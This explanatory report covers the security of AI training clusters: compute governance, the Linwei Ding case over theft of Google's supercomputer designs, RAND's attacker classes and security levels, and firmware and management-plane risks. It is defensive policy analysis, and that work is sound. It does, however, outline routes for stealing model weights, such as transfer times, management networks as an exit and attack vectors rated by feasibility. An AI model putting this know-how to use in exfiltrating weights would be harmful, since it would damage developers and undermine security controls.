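# Protecting AI training clusters and their designs from theft and copying by states and firms

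## Training clusters, what can be stolen from them, and why governments try to control computing power

A training cluster is thousands of AI chips networked to work as one machine for training a model. The most capable AI models are trained on clusters like this, and few companies can afford the largest. A cluster fills a campus of warehouse-sized buildings and needs as much electricity as a city, but the trained model is a file, as are most of the plans for building and running the cluster.

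Governments care about this difference because a building is much easier to keep from a rival than a file. Several now try to influence who can build powerful AI, and how, by controlling chips and data centres or knowing where they are. This is called compute governance, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a widely used case for it. Its weak point is copying, because a state or firm that cannot buy a cluster may smuggle the chips, steal the designs or hire the people who made them. It may also take the finished model, and then it would not need a cluster to train one.

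### The parts of a cluster

Training is a loop. Software gives each chip a share of the training data, and the chip calculates how the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) should change to fit that share better. All the chips then combine their corrections, and the next round starts. Most of the equipment in the building is there to keep this loop running quickly.

The arithmetic runs on accelerators, chips specialised for it, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Each one is packaged with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that hold the weights and the data in use. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes two layers of network connecting the accelerators. Links such as Nvidia's NVLink join those within a rack, and a second network, often InfiniBand or a fast form of Ethernet,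 joins the racks. The pooling step sends bursts of traffic across both. Each round normally waits for the slowest chip, so one congested link can leave thousands of expensive accelerators idle.

Storage systems supply the training data and save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the partly trained model that let training resume after a failure. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can halt a run of several weeks. Scheduling software such as Slurm or Kubernetes assigns work to the chips, and other software routes the work around broken ones. A good part of the value of a cluster design probably lies in knowing how to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at once.

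Each server also has a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, which lets operators restart, update or repair the machine remotely. These controllers run independently of the server's operating system and connect to their own network. The controllers and this network form the management plane. Anyone who controls it can change how a server starts up, at a level below most security tools. Users' requests and outside data enter through separate gateways.

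Power and cooling systems add 20 to 50 percent to the electricity that the computing hardware needs, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the largest sites from outside. At the end of November 2026, it ranked Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, as the biggest. The computing hardware there can draw 1,246 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The hardware is equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch uses as its standard unit.

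The cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them, is a well-documented example of cost. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* gives an October 2026 estimate of 1,037 megawatts, 818,000 H100-equivalents and $39.3 billion, or roughly $48,000 of capital for each H100-equivalent. Land clearing began in February 2024, and the first seven buildings were running by June 2025. These numbers will soon be out of date, because the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

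### What a thief might want

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists specialised chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights as the high-value contents of an AI data centre. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the US policy research institute RAND, is about a fifth item, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. The five items differ enormously in size.

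| Asset | Where it lives | Rough size | What it gives the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Servers in the data centre; before that, warehouses and lorries | One accelerator is small enough to carry; a large site holds hundreds of thousands | Computing power for any purpose, if the thief can also power and network it |
| Cluster designs and orchestration software | Code repositories, design documents, engineers' computers | Text and drawings, probably gigabytes at most | A quicker, cheaper way to make many chips work as one, including chips the thief already has |
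| Model weights | Accelerator memory, checkpoints in storage, servers that answer users | One or two terabytes per trillion weights | The finished model, without the cost of training it |
| Algorithmic insights | Code, documents, messages, experiments, people's heads | No fixed size; some fit into a short conversation | A better model from the same chips, and a start on the next one |
| Training data | Bulk storage, on the site and outside it | Terabytes for cleaned text, petabytes or more with raw video | Savings on collection and cleaning, and hints about how the developer trains |

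Current number formats use one or two bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights takes up one or two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Sending two terabytes out of the building over a line of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours, while a petabyte of training data would take three months.

Running a stolen model takes little hardware compared with training it. Sastry and colleagues guess that a single copy needs a few dozen chips, though serving a large public would take thousands. Weights drew attention early because they are valuable and fit in a small file, and for the same reason Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND built a five-level scale for protecting them. But weights become outdated, and stealing them doesn't give the thief any particular ability to make next year's model.

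Insights keep their value better in that respect, but they are much harder to secure. A company can store its weights in one place and guard them there, while insights, according to RAND, are spread across code, documents, conversations and human expertise. Seeing someone's screen can be enough to learn one.

Chips are the only item in the table that goes missing when stolen. The owner of a copied file still has the file and may never notice the theft. Brookings points out that an H100 is portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a far larger processor, is much harder to steal. A few hundred H100s can run a stolen model, but a thief would need far more to match the cluster that trained it.

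### Four properties of computing power

The argument for compute governance is that computing power matters a great deal to frontier AI and that governments can control it.

Sastry and colleagues cite data showing that the compute behind notable models doubled roughly every six months after 2010. Chips improved too, but their performance per dollar took two years or more to double, so most of the growth came from buying more of them. OpenAI published a paper on the method behind GPT-3, its 2020 language model, but for most people that was not enough to replicate it. The first groups to succeed already had a lot of compute or had large grants from someone who did. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. They add that more compute in initial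 training still helps, and one of the newer techniques is to let the model use more compute when it answers.

The second step depends on four properties of computing power: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. Sastry and colleagues score it "high" on all four. None of the other things they score (data, algorithms, talent and the trained model) gets more than one "high".

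Detectability is a stronger part of the case for controlling computing power than it was in early 2024, when Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that used up to dozens of megawatts. The largest sites have since passed a thousand megawatts. Epoch AI's work is a fair test of detectability because its staff have no inside access and rely on satellite images, permits and company statements. In September 2025 they counted 121 chillers at Colossus 2 and inferred enough cooling for about 200 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records that the company behind the site later gave a figure of approximately 210 megawatts in its share prospectus, for what Epoch takes to be the same cluster.

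Not every estimate will be that close. About 80 percent of the time the true figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, so New Carlisle could plausibly be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 megawatts. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, where companies file permits and prospectuses. The database also includes Alibaba's site at Zhangbei in China, at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, but an owner could make a cluster harder to assess by hiding it underground or inside another industrial plant. Satellite images also don't show what the chips are working on. Developers have begun to spread single training runs over several sites, though the sites that Microsoft links with dedicated fibre are each still very large.

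Of all the kinds of theft, stealing weights makes detection hardest, because the stolen copy can run on a few racks in an ordinary server room, whereas the cluster that trained the original was visible in satellite images.

Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is also rivalrous, meaning that two jobs cannot use the same capacity at once. Operators who notice a hacker using their cluster can cut off the hacker's access, but they have no comparable way to stop someone from using a copied file. Sastry and colleagues rate the excludability of weights and data "medium" and that of algorithms "low". One of their examples is RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Stealing weights or insights therefore bypasses the exclusion that chips make possible. Smuggling chips also bypasses it,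 but only for the hardware smuggled, because the seller has no easy way to cut off whoever ends up holding it.

Computing power is quantifiable because regulators can count chips, look up their speed, and estimate what a cluster could train. This is the property that stolen insights weaken. If a new technique produces the same model with half the compute, each chip can do twice as much training, and a legal threshold written in units of compute covers fewer models than its drafters intended. Better cluster software has a similar effect because it gets more useful work from the same or worse hardware. In both cases the chip count is still accurate, but it is a poorer guide to what a cluster can train. Legitimate progress in algorithms has the same effect, and Sastry and colleagues accept that thresholds would need regular revision because of it.

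The last property, concentration, is what gives governments leverage over computing power. According to the 2024 paper, the Taiwanese company TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs. Since October 2022 the United States has used this concentration to impose export controls on chips and chipmaking tools bound for China. Chip design looks less concentrated now than it did in the 2024 paper. Guo and Tomlinson observe that model developers increasingly make their own chips, and New Carlisle runs on Amazon's. A stolen accelerator design would make chip design less concentrated still, as would one lawfully reverse-engineered from a purchased chip. But even a state with a perfect copy of a leading design would need a manufacturer able to produce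 it in volume, and manufacturing is the most concentrated stage.

Stolen training data barely touches any of the four. The thief still needs a cluster to use it.

### Theft, reverse engineering, hiring and independent invention

A state or firm can obtain a working equivalent of a rival's cluster in several ways, only some of which are illegal. Theft means taking files, hardware or secrets without permission, and can be committed by outsiders or insiders. In one alleged insider case, US prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of taking the company's AI supercomputer designs. Smuggling is a separate offence, in which smugglers usually pay for the chips but send them to prohibited destinations.

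Reverse engineering starts from something the engineer holds lawfully. A company buys a rival's accelerator or a whole rack, takes it apart, measures it and works out how it functions. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 forbids acquiring a trade secret by "improper means", which it expressly defines to exclude reverse engineering and independent derivation. The European Union's trade secrets directive of the same year has a similar rule. However, a patent holder can sue someone who reached the same invention alone, and a sales contract may forbid taking the product apart. Reverse engineering also works only on what a buyer can get, so it can't reveal scheduling code that never leaves the developer's servers.

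Distillation falls between the two. An outsider sends a model large numbers of queries and trains a cheaper model to imitate the answers, without taking any files. Guo and Tomlinson call this intellectual property theft, but whether it is theft is still an open question. A sceptic could reply that the imitator has studied a publicly available product, and that the real complaint is a breach of the terms of service.

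Hiring is even harder to police. An engineer who changes jobs is allowed to take general skill and experience, but not the old employer's documents or specific secrets. This distinction is fairly clear for cluster designs, since someone either copied the files or did not. It is harder to draw for insights, because an engineer's skill and the employer's secret can be the same knowledge. Democracies are reluctant to stop people from changing jobs, and Sastry and colleagues think civil liberties rightly limit what governments can do about talent.

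That leaves independent invention, which includes building on published work. Much of the software in a cluster is already open source, including Slurm, Kubernetes and PyTorch, a standard library for training models. Developers keep the rest secret, and they probably keep more secret now than they used to. Sastry and colleagues contrast GPT-2, whose workings OpenAI described in some detail in 2019, with GPT-4, about which it disclosed far less four years later.

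These distinctions matter for policy because security measures and prosecutions work only against theft. If a rival could lawfully rebuild a design in eighteen months, stealing it would save the rival at most eighteen months, and perfect security would protect the owner's lead for no longer than that. For a state that is short of chips, however, stealing model weights may save years, because training a comparable model lawfully requires a large cluster.

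Resemblance between two clusters is weak evidence of theft, because engineers who work under the same physical constraints and buy from the same few suppliers will often arrive at similar layouts. A case for theft needs more specific evidence, such as access logs or the copied files themselves.

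## The theft of Google's AI supercomputer designs

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, spent about a year copying confidential documents on the company's AI supercomputers to a personal account, while taking on roles at two Chinese companies without telling Google. US prosecutors had both the access logs and the copied files. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions that August, so the courts currently hold that Ding stole cluster designs, but not that he meant to help the Chinese government. Both sides are appealing.

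### A year of copying

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software that lets GPUs run efficiently in its supercomputing data centres. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), the job gave him authorised access to confidential material about the hardware, the software that runs it and the models it supports.

From 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023, he copied text from Google's files into a note-taking application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account. Prosecutors said this method helped him escape immediate detection. The government's final count was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. The trial dealt with only the 105 documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets.

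About three weeks after the first upload, the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a young Chinese technology company, began emailing Ding. The emails show that the company offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent the five months from late October 2022 in China, where he joined meetings to raise money for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was its chief executive. Zhisuan proposed to develop a cluster management system, the software that assigns work to thousands of chips. This was close to Ding's work at Google.

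Zhisuan won a place at MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, and Ding pitched the company at the incubator's investor conference in Beijing on 24 November 2023. A few days later, he circulated a company document that described experience with Google's platform of ten thousand "cards" (accelerators), followed by the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He also told investors he was one of ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

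### How Google found out, and what its safeguards missed

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told a company investigator on 8 December that he had wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave. He then signed an affidavit stating that he had permanently deleted all copies of Google's information, without mentioning the thousand or so files he had taken earlier. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January, and on 26 December he resigned. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* reports that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning, which places the download after the affidavit.

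Around 29 December Google learned that Ding had appeared in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his activity history, where it found the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days in December when Ding was in China. Google's security staff collected the laptop on 4 January, and the FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January, the day before his flight. The FBI found the files in his cloud account a week later. The authorities arrested him in March 2024.

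Google had most of the defences one would expect, including guards, cameras, badge readers, checks on every device that joined its network, and two-factor login for employees. None of these could stop someone with authorised access. The system that monitored data leaving the network was more relevant, but it failed for nearly a year. Google's logs recorded the uploads, but nobody connected them with a theft until almost eight months after the last one.

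Two other safeguards probably should have worked better. One was an alarm for "impossible" locations, which compared where employees badged in with where they logged in. A colleague swiped Ding's badge in California while he was in China, which is close to the case the alarm was designed for, but Google discovered the swipes from the cameras. The other safeguard automatically limited network access for employees travelling in China, yet Ding uploaded files from there. After catching him, Google accepted his word that he had deleted everything and left him with network access for another three weeks.

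The monitoring caught the December uploads within six days. Investigators then used the logs and cameras to reconstruct what had happened, and the remote lock stopped Ding from using the laptop. But news of a presentation to investors prompted Google to search the logs. If Ding had kept quieter about his company, he might well have caught his flight. Tighter limits on which engineers could read which documents might have reduced what he could take, though he would still have needed much of it for his job.

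### What the documents covered

The case began with the Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), whose four counts covered specifications for Google's GPU systems, its cluster management system, and two versions of its TPU. Prosecutors later sorted the material into seven categories and added Google's network card.

The TPU documents described the chip in detail, including its instruction sets, the internal specifications of its main processing core, its connection to high-bandwidth memory and the links that let TPUs communicate directly. Other documents described the machines that hold the chips and the systems built from them. These documents would help a company reduce its dependence on Nvidia, which was one of Google's reasons for designing TPUs. One set of specifications was for TPU version 6, which Google did not announce until May 2024, more than a year after Ding's uploads ended.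 But the chip designs were probably the hardest part of the stolen material to use for a start-up that had not arranged a manufacturer.

The GPU documents were more immediately useful because anyone who had obtained enough GPUs could borrow from Google's designs without making a chip. Google buys its GPUs, but it designs the machines that hold them and the system that networks, powers and cools thousands of them.

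Other documents explained how Google's software manages communication between chips and divides large groups of them among different jobs. The cluster management system, which prosecutors called the "brain" of the data centres, sits above these programs and decides which tasks run first and on what hardware. Free schedulers such as Slurm exist, so someone building a cluster would want Google's designs for whatever they did better at keeping the chips busy.

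The last group concerned the SmartNIC, a network card that takes over networking tasks from a server's main processor. Google's version includes its own chip component that moves large amounts of data with very little delay. Since one slow link can hold up a whole training run, a better network card can make every accelerator in the cluster more productive.

Experts at the trial disagreed about how much these documents would have helped a competitor. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* reports that the prosecution's experts thought the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that took Google more than ten years to develop. Steve Novak, a chip engineer who testified for the defence, agreed that some of the information would be valuable to competitors but said they could not use it to copy Google's data-centre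 technology (Miller, 2026). These positions are fairly close, since a document can save an engineering team a year of false starts and still leave out most of what the team needs to build the machine. The jury did not have to decide whether Zhisuan would have succeeded, because both offences depend on what Ding took and what he intended.

### The two offences

Both offences come from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. For either, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly took, copied or possessed a trade secret without authorisation, or committed one of several similar acts. Information counts as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. The offences differ in what else prosecutors must prove.

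| | Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any, including strategic or reputational |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent | Intent or knowledge |
| Injury to the owner | The defendant intended it or knew of it | No proof needed |
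| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | No proof needed |
| Maximum for an individual, per count | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

The definition of "foreign instrumentality", quoted in the law firm Sidley Austin's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, includes any entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors. A state university or a city-owned computing company could qualify.

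Before the trial, Ding's lawyers tried to have the espionage counts dismissed, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to one. Chhabria rejected both arguments, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*. Prosecutors need to prove only what the defendant intended or knew, not that a foreign state was involved in the theft or received anything.

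### The defence to the theft charges

At the trial, Ding's lawyers mainly argued that the documents were not trade secrets. The law protects trade secrets only if their owner has taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. The lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that some of the information was already public in patents. Prosecutors said that only employees whose jobs required it could see the sensitive material.

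The jury deliberated for three hours and sided with the prosecutors on all seven categories. The defence may still have been right about the 160,000 readers. A company's security can meet a legal test of reasonable measures and still be far too weak to stop a foreign intelligence service, and when so many people can open a document, one disloyal reader is enough to leak it.

The defence also described the files as personal notes that helped Ding remember his work. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) quotes his lawyer Lora Krsulich telling the jury that "you can be a bad employee" without committing a crime. Another defence lawyer, Grant Fondo, said in closing that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. The Wire China reported that prosecutors had offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the secrets to anyone.

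This doesn't answer the charge, because the crime requires only taking the documents with the necessary intent, not using them. Ding's pitches to investors were fairly clear evidence of that intent, since he promised in them to copy and modify Google's technology. In June 2026 Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions or order a new trial on them. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). He also rejected arguments that prosecutors should have identified which portions of each document were secret and that they had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

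### Why the espionage convictions fell

To prove that Ding also meant to benefit the Chinese government, prosecutors relied largely on what he wrote in late 2023. A November presentation for investors cited national policies encouraging AI and high-performance computing. In December he prepared an application to a talent programme in Shanghai, one of the state-sponsored schemes that pay researchers to bring expertise to China. He wrote that his product would help China reach computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". An internal Zhisuan memo that month described plans to sell to government agencies and universities. Prosecutors also told the jury that he intended to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and work with them on custom chips.

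Chhabria had doubted parts of this argument from the beginning. In his pre-trial order, he called it "dubious" that Ding wanted to benefit the Chinese state rather than himself. Founders everywhere tell investors that their companies fit government policy. The planned sales to public bodies were better evidence, and he let the charges proceed because of them.

The charges failed because every count in the indictment covered dates between June 2022 and 17 April 2023, while the evidence of Ding's interest in state customers dated from the following autumn. Prosecutors argued that a jury could reasonably infer he had planned this all along. At a hearing in May 2026, the judge called that "too great a leap".

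Prosecutors also pointed to the December 2023 download, which did come after the contacts with state bodies. Chhabria replied that Ding had already stolen those files, so moving them to another device was not a new theft. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reports that Chhabria added at a second hearing that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a theft.

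On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". There was no sign that Ding's colleagues in China worked for the state, or that he planned to give the secrets to anyone in government.

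On this reading, an insider who steals designs first and looks for a government customer later commits theft but not economic espionage. An engineer could plausibly act in that order, which is awkward for a law meant to deter transfers to foreign states. Prosecutors might have avoided the problem by charging possession of stolen secrets in late 2023, but the indictment's possession charge has the same end date in April.

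The evidence was stronger in another engineer's case. The Second Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, upheld Xiaoqing Zheng's conviction for conspiracy to commit economic espionage over turbine designs. Like Ding, Zheng had founded businesses in China and explained how they served national policy. But according to the summary in the Federal Reporter, he had also sought funding from Chinese local governments and sent the stolen secrets to his partner. Ding's case is in a different circuit, so the decision doesn't bind the court that will hear the appeals, though government lawyers will presumably cite it.

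Prosecutors can struggle to win a conviction even when the link to a state appears direct. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group that it had accused of obtaining DuPont's method for making a white pigment. The department gave no explanation for ending the prosecution, which had lasted more than a decade and had already reached trial.

### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

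Prosecutors asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), and the defence asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to twelve months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* notes that the judge considered the standard range of zero to six months too low.

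The judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he had called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his acquittal ruling less than two weeks earlier. Both descriptions are partly accurate. Ding copied documents steadily for a year, but his plans for using them seem to have been much less developed. His lawyers say that his startup, Zhisuan, is now defunct.

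The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction. Because the jury had found him guilty of espionage, the appeals court could restore that verdict without another trial.

On 19 October 2026 the State Department also sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three of the incubator's affiliates under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. This law, in force since January 2023, allows sanctions on foreigners who knowingly engage in or benefit from significant theft of US trade secrets. The department can impose them without convincing a jury, including on companies and investors that have no staff or offices in the United States.

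MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. But prosecutors alleged in the indictment that Ding signed over a seven percent stake to a MiraclePlus affiliate in return for capital. China's commerce ministry also objected to the US sanctions and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

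### Later prosecutions of insiders

Prominent cases against industry insiders in 2026 have mostly involved servers rather than designs. The Department of Justice charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send American-assembled AI servers to China in breach of export controls (*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager, over a scheme involving 130 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

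Smuggling cases are probably easier to bring than cases over stolen designs. A server has a serial number, a buyer and a shipping record, and prosecutors don't have to prove that it was secret or that the smuggler meant to help a government. Stolen designs have none of those records, and an employer may not look for a theft unless it has some other reason to suspect one.

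## How attackers reach a training cluster, and the scale for rating defences

Ding already had a badge and a login, but outsiders have to find their own way in. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways they might do it, which RAND calls attack vectors. The report also introduced the scale that people in AI security commonly use to rate how well a company protects its models, and against which attackers.

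The attack vectors fall into nine categories, and strong defences against one do not protect against the others. Four are ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, using someone else's credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and going around that system, for instance through a badly configured server. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as planting malicious code in machine-learning software. The rest are wiretaps and other unusual ways of reaching data, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion. The attacks range from using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full control of a device to a military takeover of the building.

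### Five classes of attacker and five levels of defence

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, according to what they can put into a single operation. Each class has a matching security level.

| Class | Rough resources for one operation | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | SL1: likely stops amateurs |
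| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with good access | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard operations by leading agencies |
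| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus decades of state infrastructure | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these |

Ding belongs in OC3, RAND's category for insiders and criminal gangs. The two groups have little in common, but a company has to spend about the same amount to guard against each.

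The same organisations will often carry out both OC4 and OC5 operations. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful they consider most important. The level of defence a cluster needs therefore depends partly on which state is interested and partly on how much that state wants what the cluster holds.

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The number of independent layers of security rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND makes weaker claims about the protection that the higher levels provide, and in 2024 it judged SL5 impossible to achieve. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* later proposed an SL5 design for sites that run finished models, with limited connectivity and fixed software. The design would be harder to use for training because engineers change the software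 all the time.

The scale measures only protection against the theft of weights. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a partly redacted report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris (2025) object that it leaves out sabotage and the problems of training across several sites. Intelligence officials also told them that states train or back some non-state groups, so a company that worries only about gangs may still need measures from SL4 or SL5. In 2026, RAND published a separate set of levels for algorithmic insights. It kept the five attacker classes and added six attack vectors, for a total of 44.

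### How far to trust the ratings

RAND rated every vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. These are some of the scores that matter most for a training cluster. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, and an air-gapped network has no connection to the outside.

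| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in software that nobody has updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Discovering a zero-day and using it | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Drawing on a large supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding extra, less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
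| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching an air-gapped network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The scores come from expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Experts proposed scores, commented on drafts and argued about them in workshops. RAND then settled on a rough average, which it calls a "center of mass". Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. A score that nobody disputed may therefore rest on very few opinions.

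A score is the chance that one step of an attack works against an average technology company with SL1 defences, not the chance that someone steals the weights. An attacker who needs three steps, each with an even chance, will complete all three only one time in eight. But attackers can try again. Ten independent attempts with a 20 percent chance each would produce at least one success about 89 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a company that notices one will look for the next. Even so, the risk from a state that can run a hundred operations a year is higher than a score of 1 suggests.

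The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They disagreed about physical entry, suppliers, side channels and almost everything involving OC4 and OC5. RAND (2024) reports that some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Averaging such opposed views is not very useful. This limits how much the scores can help in protecting frontier clusters, which are likely to interest states, because the scores are most reliable for hobbyists and gangs.

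RAND counts eight vectors as feasible only for OC4 and OC5, but its table of scores shows nine and its introduction refers to about a dozen, which is a smaller sign of the imprecision.

RAND thinks its scores are more likely to be too low than too high, because capable states hide their operations. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is a good argument, but RAND's method also has a bias. RAND threw out opinions that contradicted the evidence, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible when several groups had carried it out. Evidence of that kind can show that an attack is possible but hardly ever that it is impossible, so the corrections would mostly have raised scores.

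The ratings are probably best used for ranking. It seems safe to say, for example, that a gang will find it easier to exploit old software than to read a chip's radio emissions. It would be a mistake to use the ratings to calculate a given company's chance of losing its weights. They also aren't directly comparable with RAND's 2026 ratings for insights, which started as yes-or-no answers.

### The management plane and firmware

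Most of RAND's attack vectors would work just as well against a bank, but some routes depend on how operators build and run AI data centres. Of these, the management plane gives an attacker the most control.

An attacker who takes over the baseboard management controllers can shut servers down or alter their firmware, the low-level software that starts the hardware before the operating system loads. Altered firmware survives when the operator wipes the disks and reinstalls everything on them. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, warns that a compromise of these controllers can cascade across a cluster. In July 2026 the trade news site SecurityWeek reported that Lava Labs had listed an insecure management plane among the top ten risks to AI data centres.

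Most security tools can't monitor activity that far down, and inspecting network traffic also helps less than usual. Companies traditionally inspect traffic as it enters or leaves their network, but a training cluster sends enormous volumes between its own machines, which FAI notes makes inspection along the way less useful. Guo and Tomlinson write that the size and speed of these clusters also make it hard to spot anomalies in logs in real time.

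The attacker still has to reach the separate management network. Guo and Tomlinson list known weaknesses in the controllers that would help, including insecure remote interfaces and leaked credentials. Against tampered firmware, they recommend hardware that checks the code before it runs. An attacker who controls a server must also get the data out. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), identifies management networks as one possible exit for stolen weights. But these networks mostly carry commands and readings such as temperature, so terabytes of outgoing data should stand out if someone is monitoring the traffic.

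### Hardware altered before delivery

The controllers are also an example of a supply problem. According to Harris and Harris, ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes 70 percent of the world's controller chips. Someone who corrupted its products could get a foothold in servers at many companies at once. Harris and Harris say one should expect China to be targeting ASPEED already, which is reasonable, but they give no evidence that anyone has succeeded.

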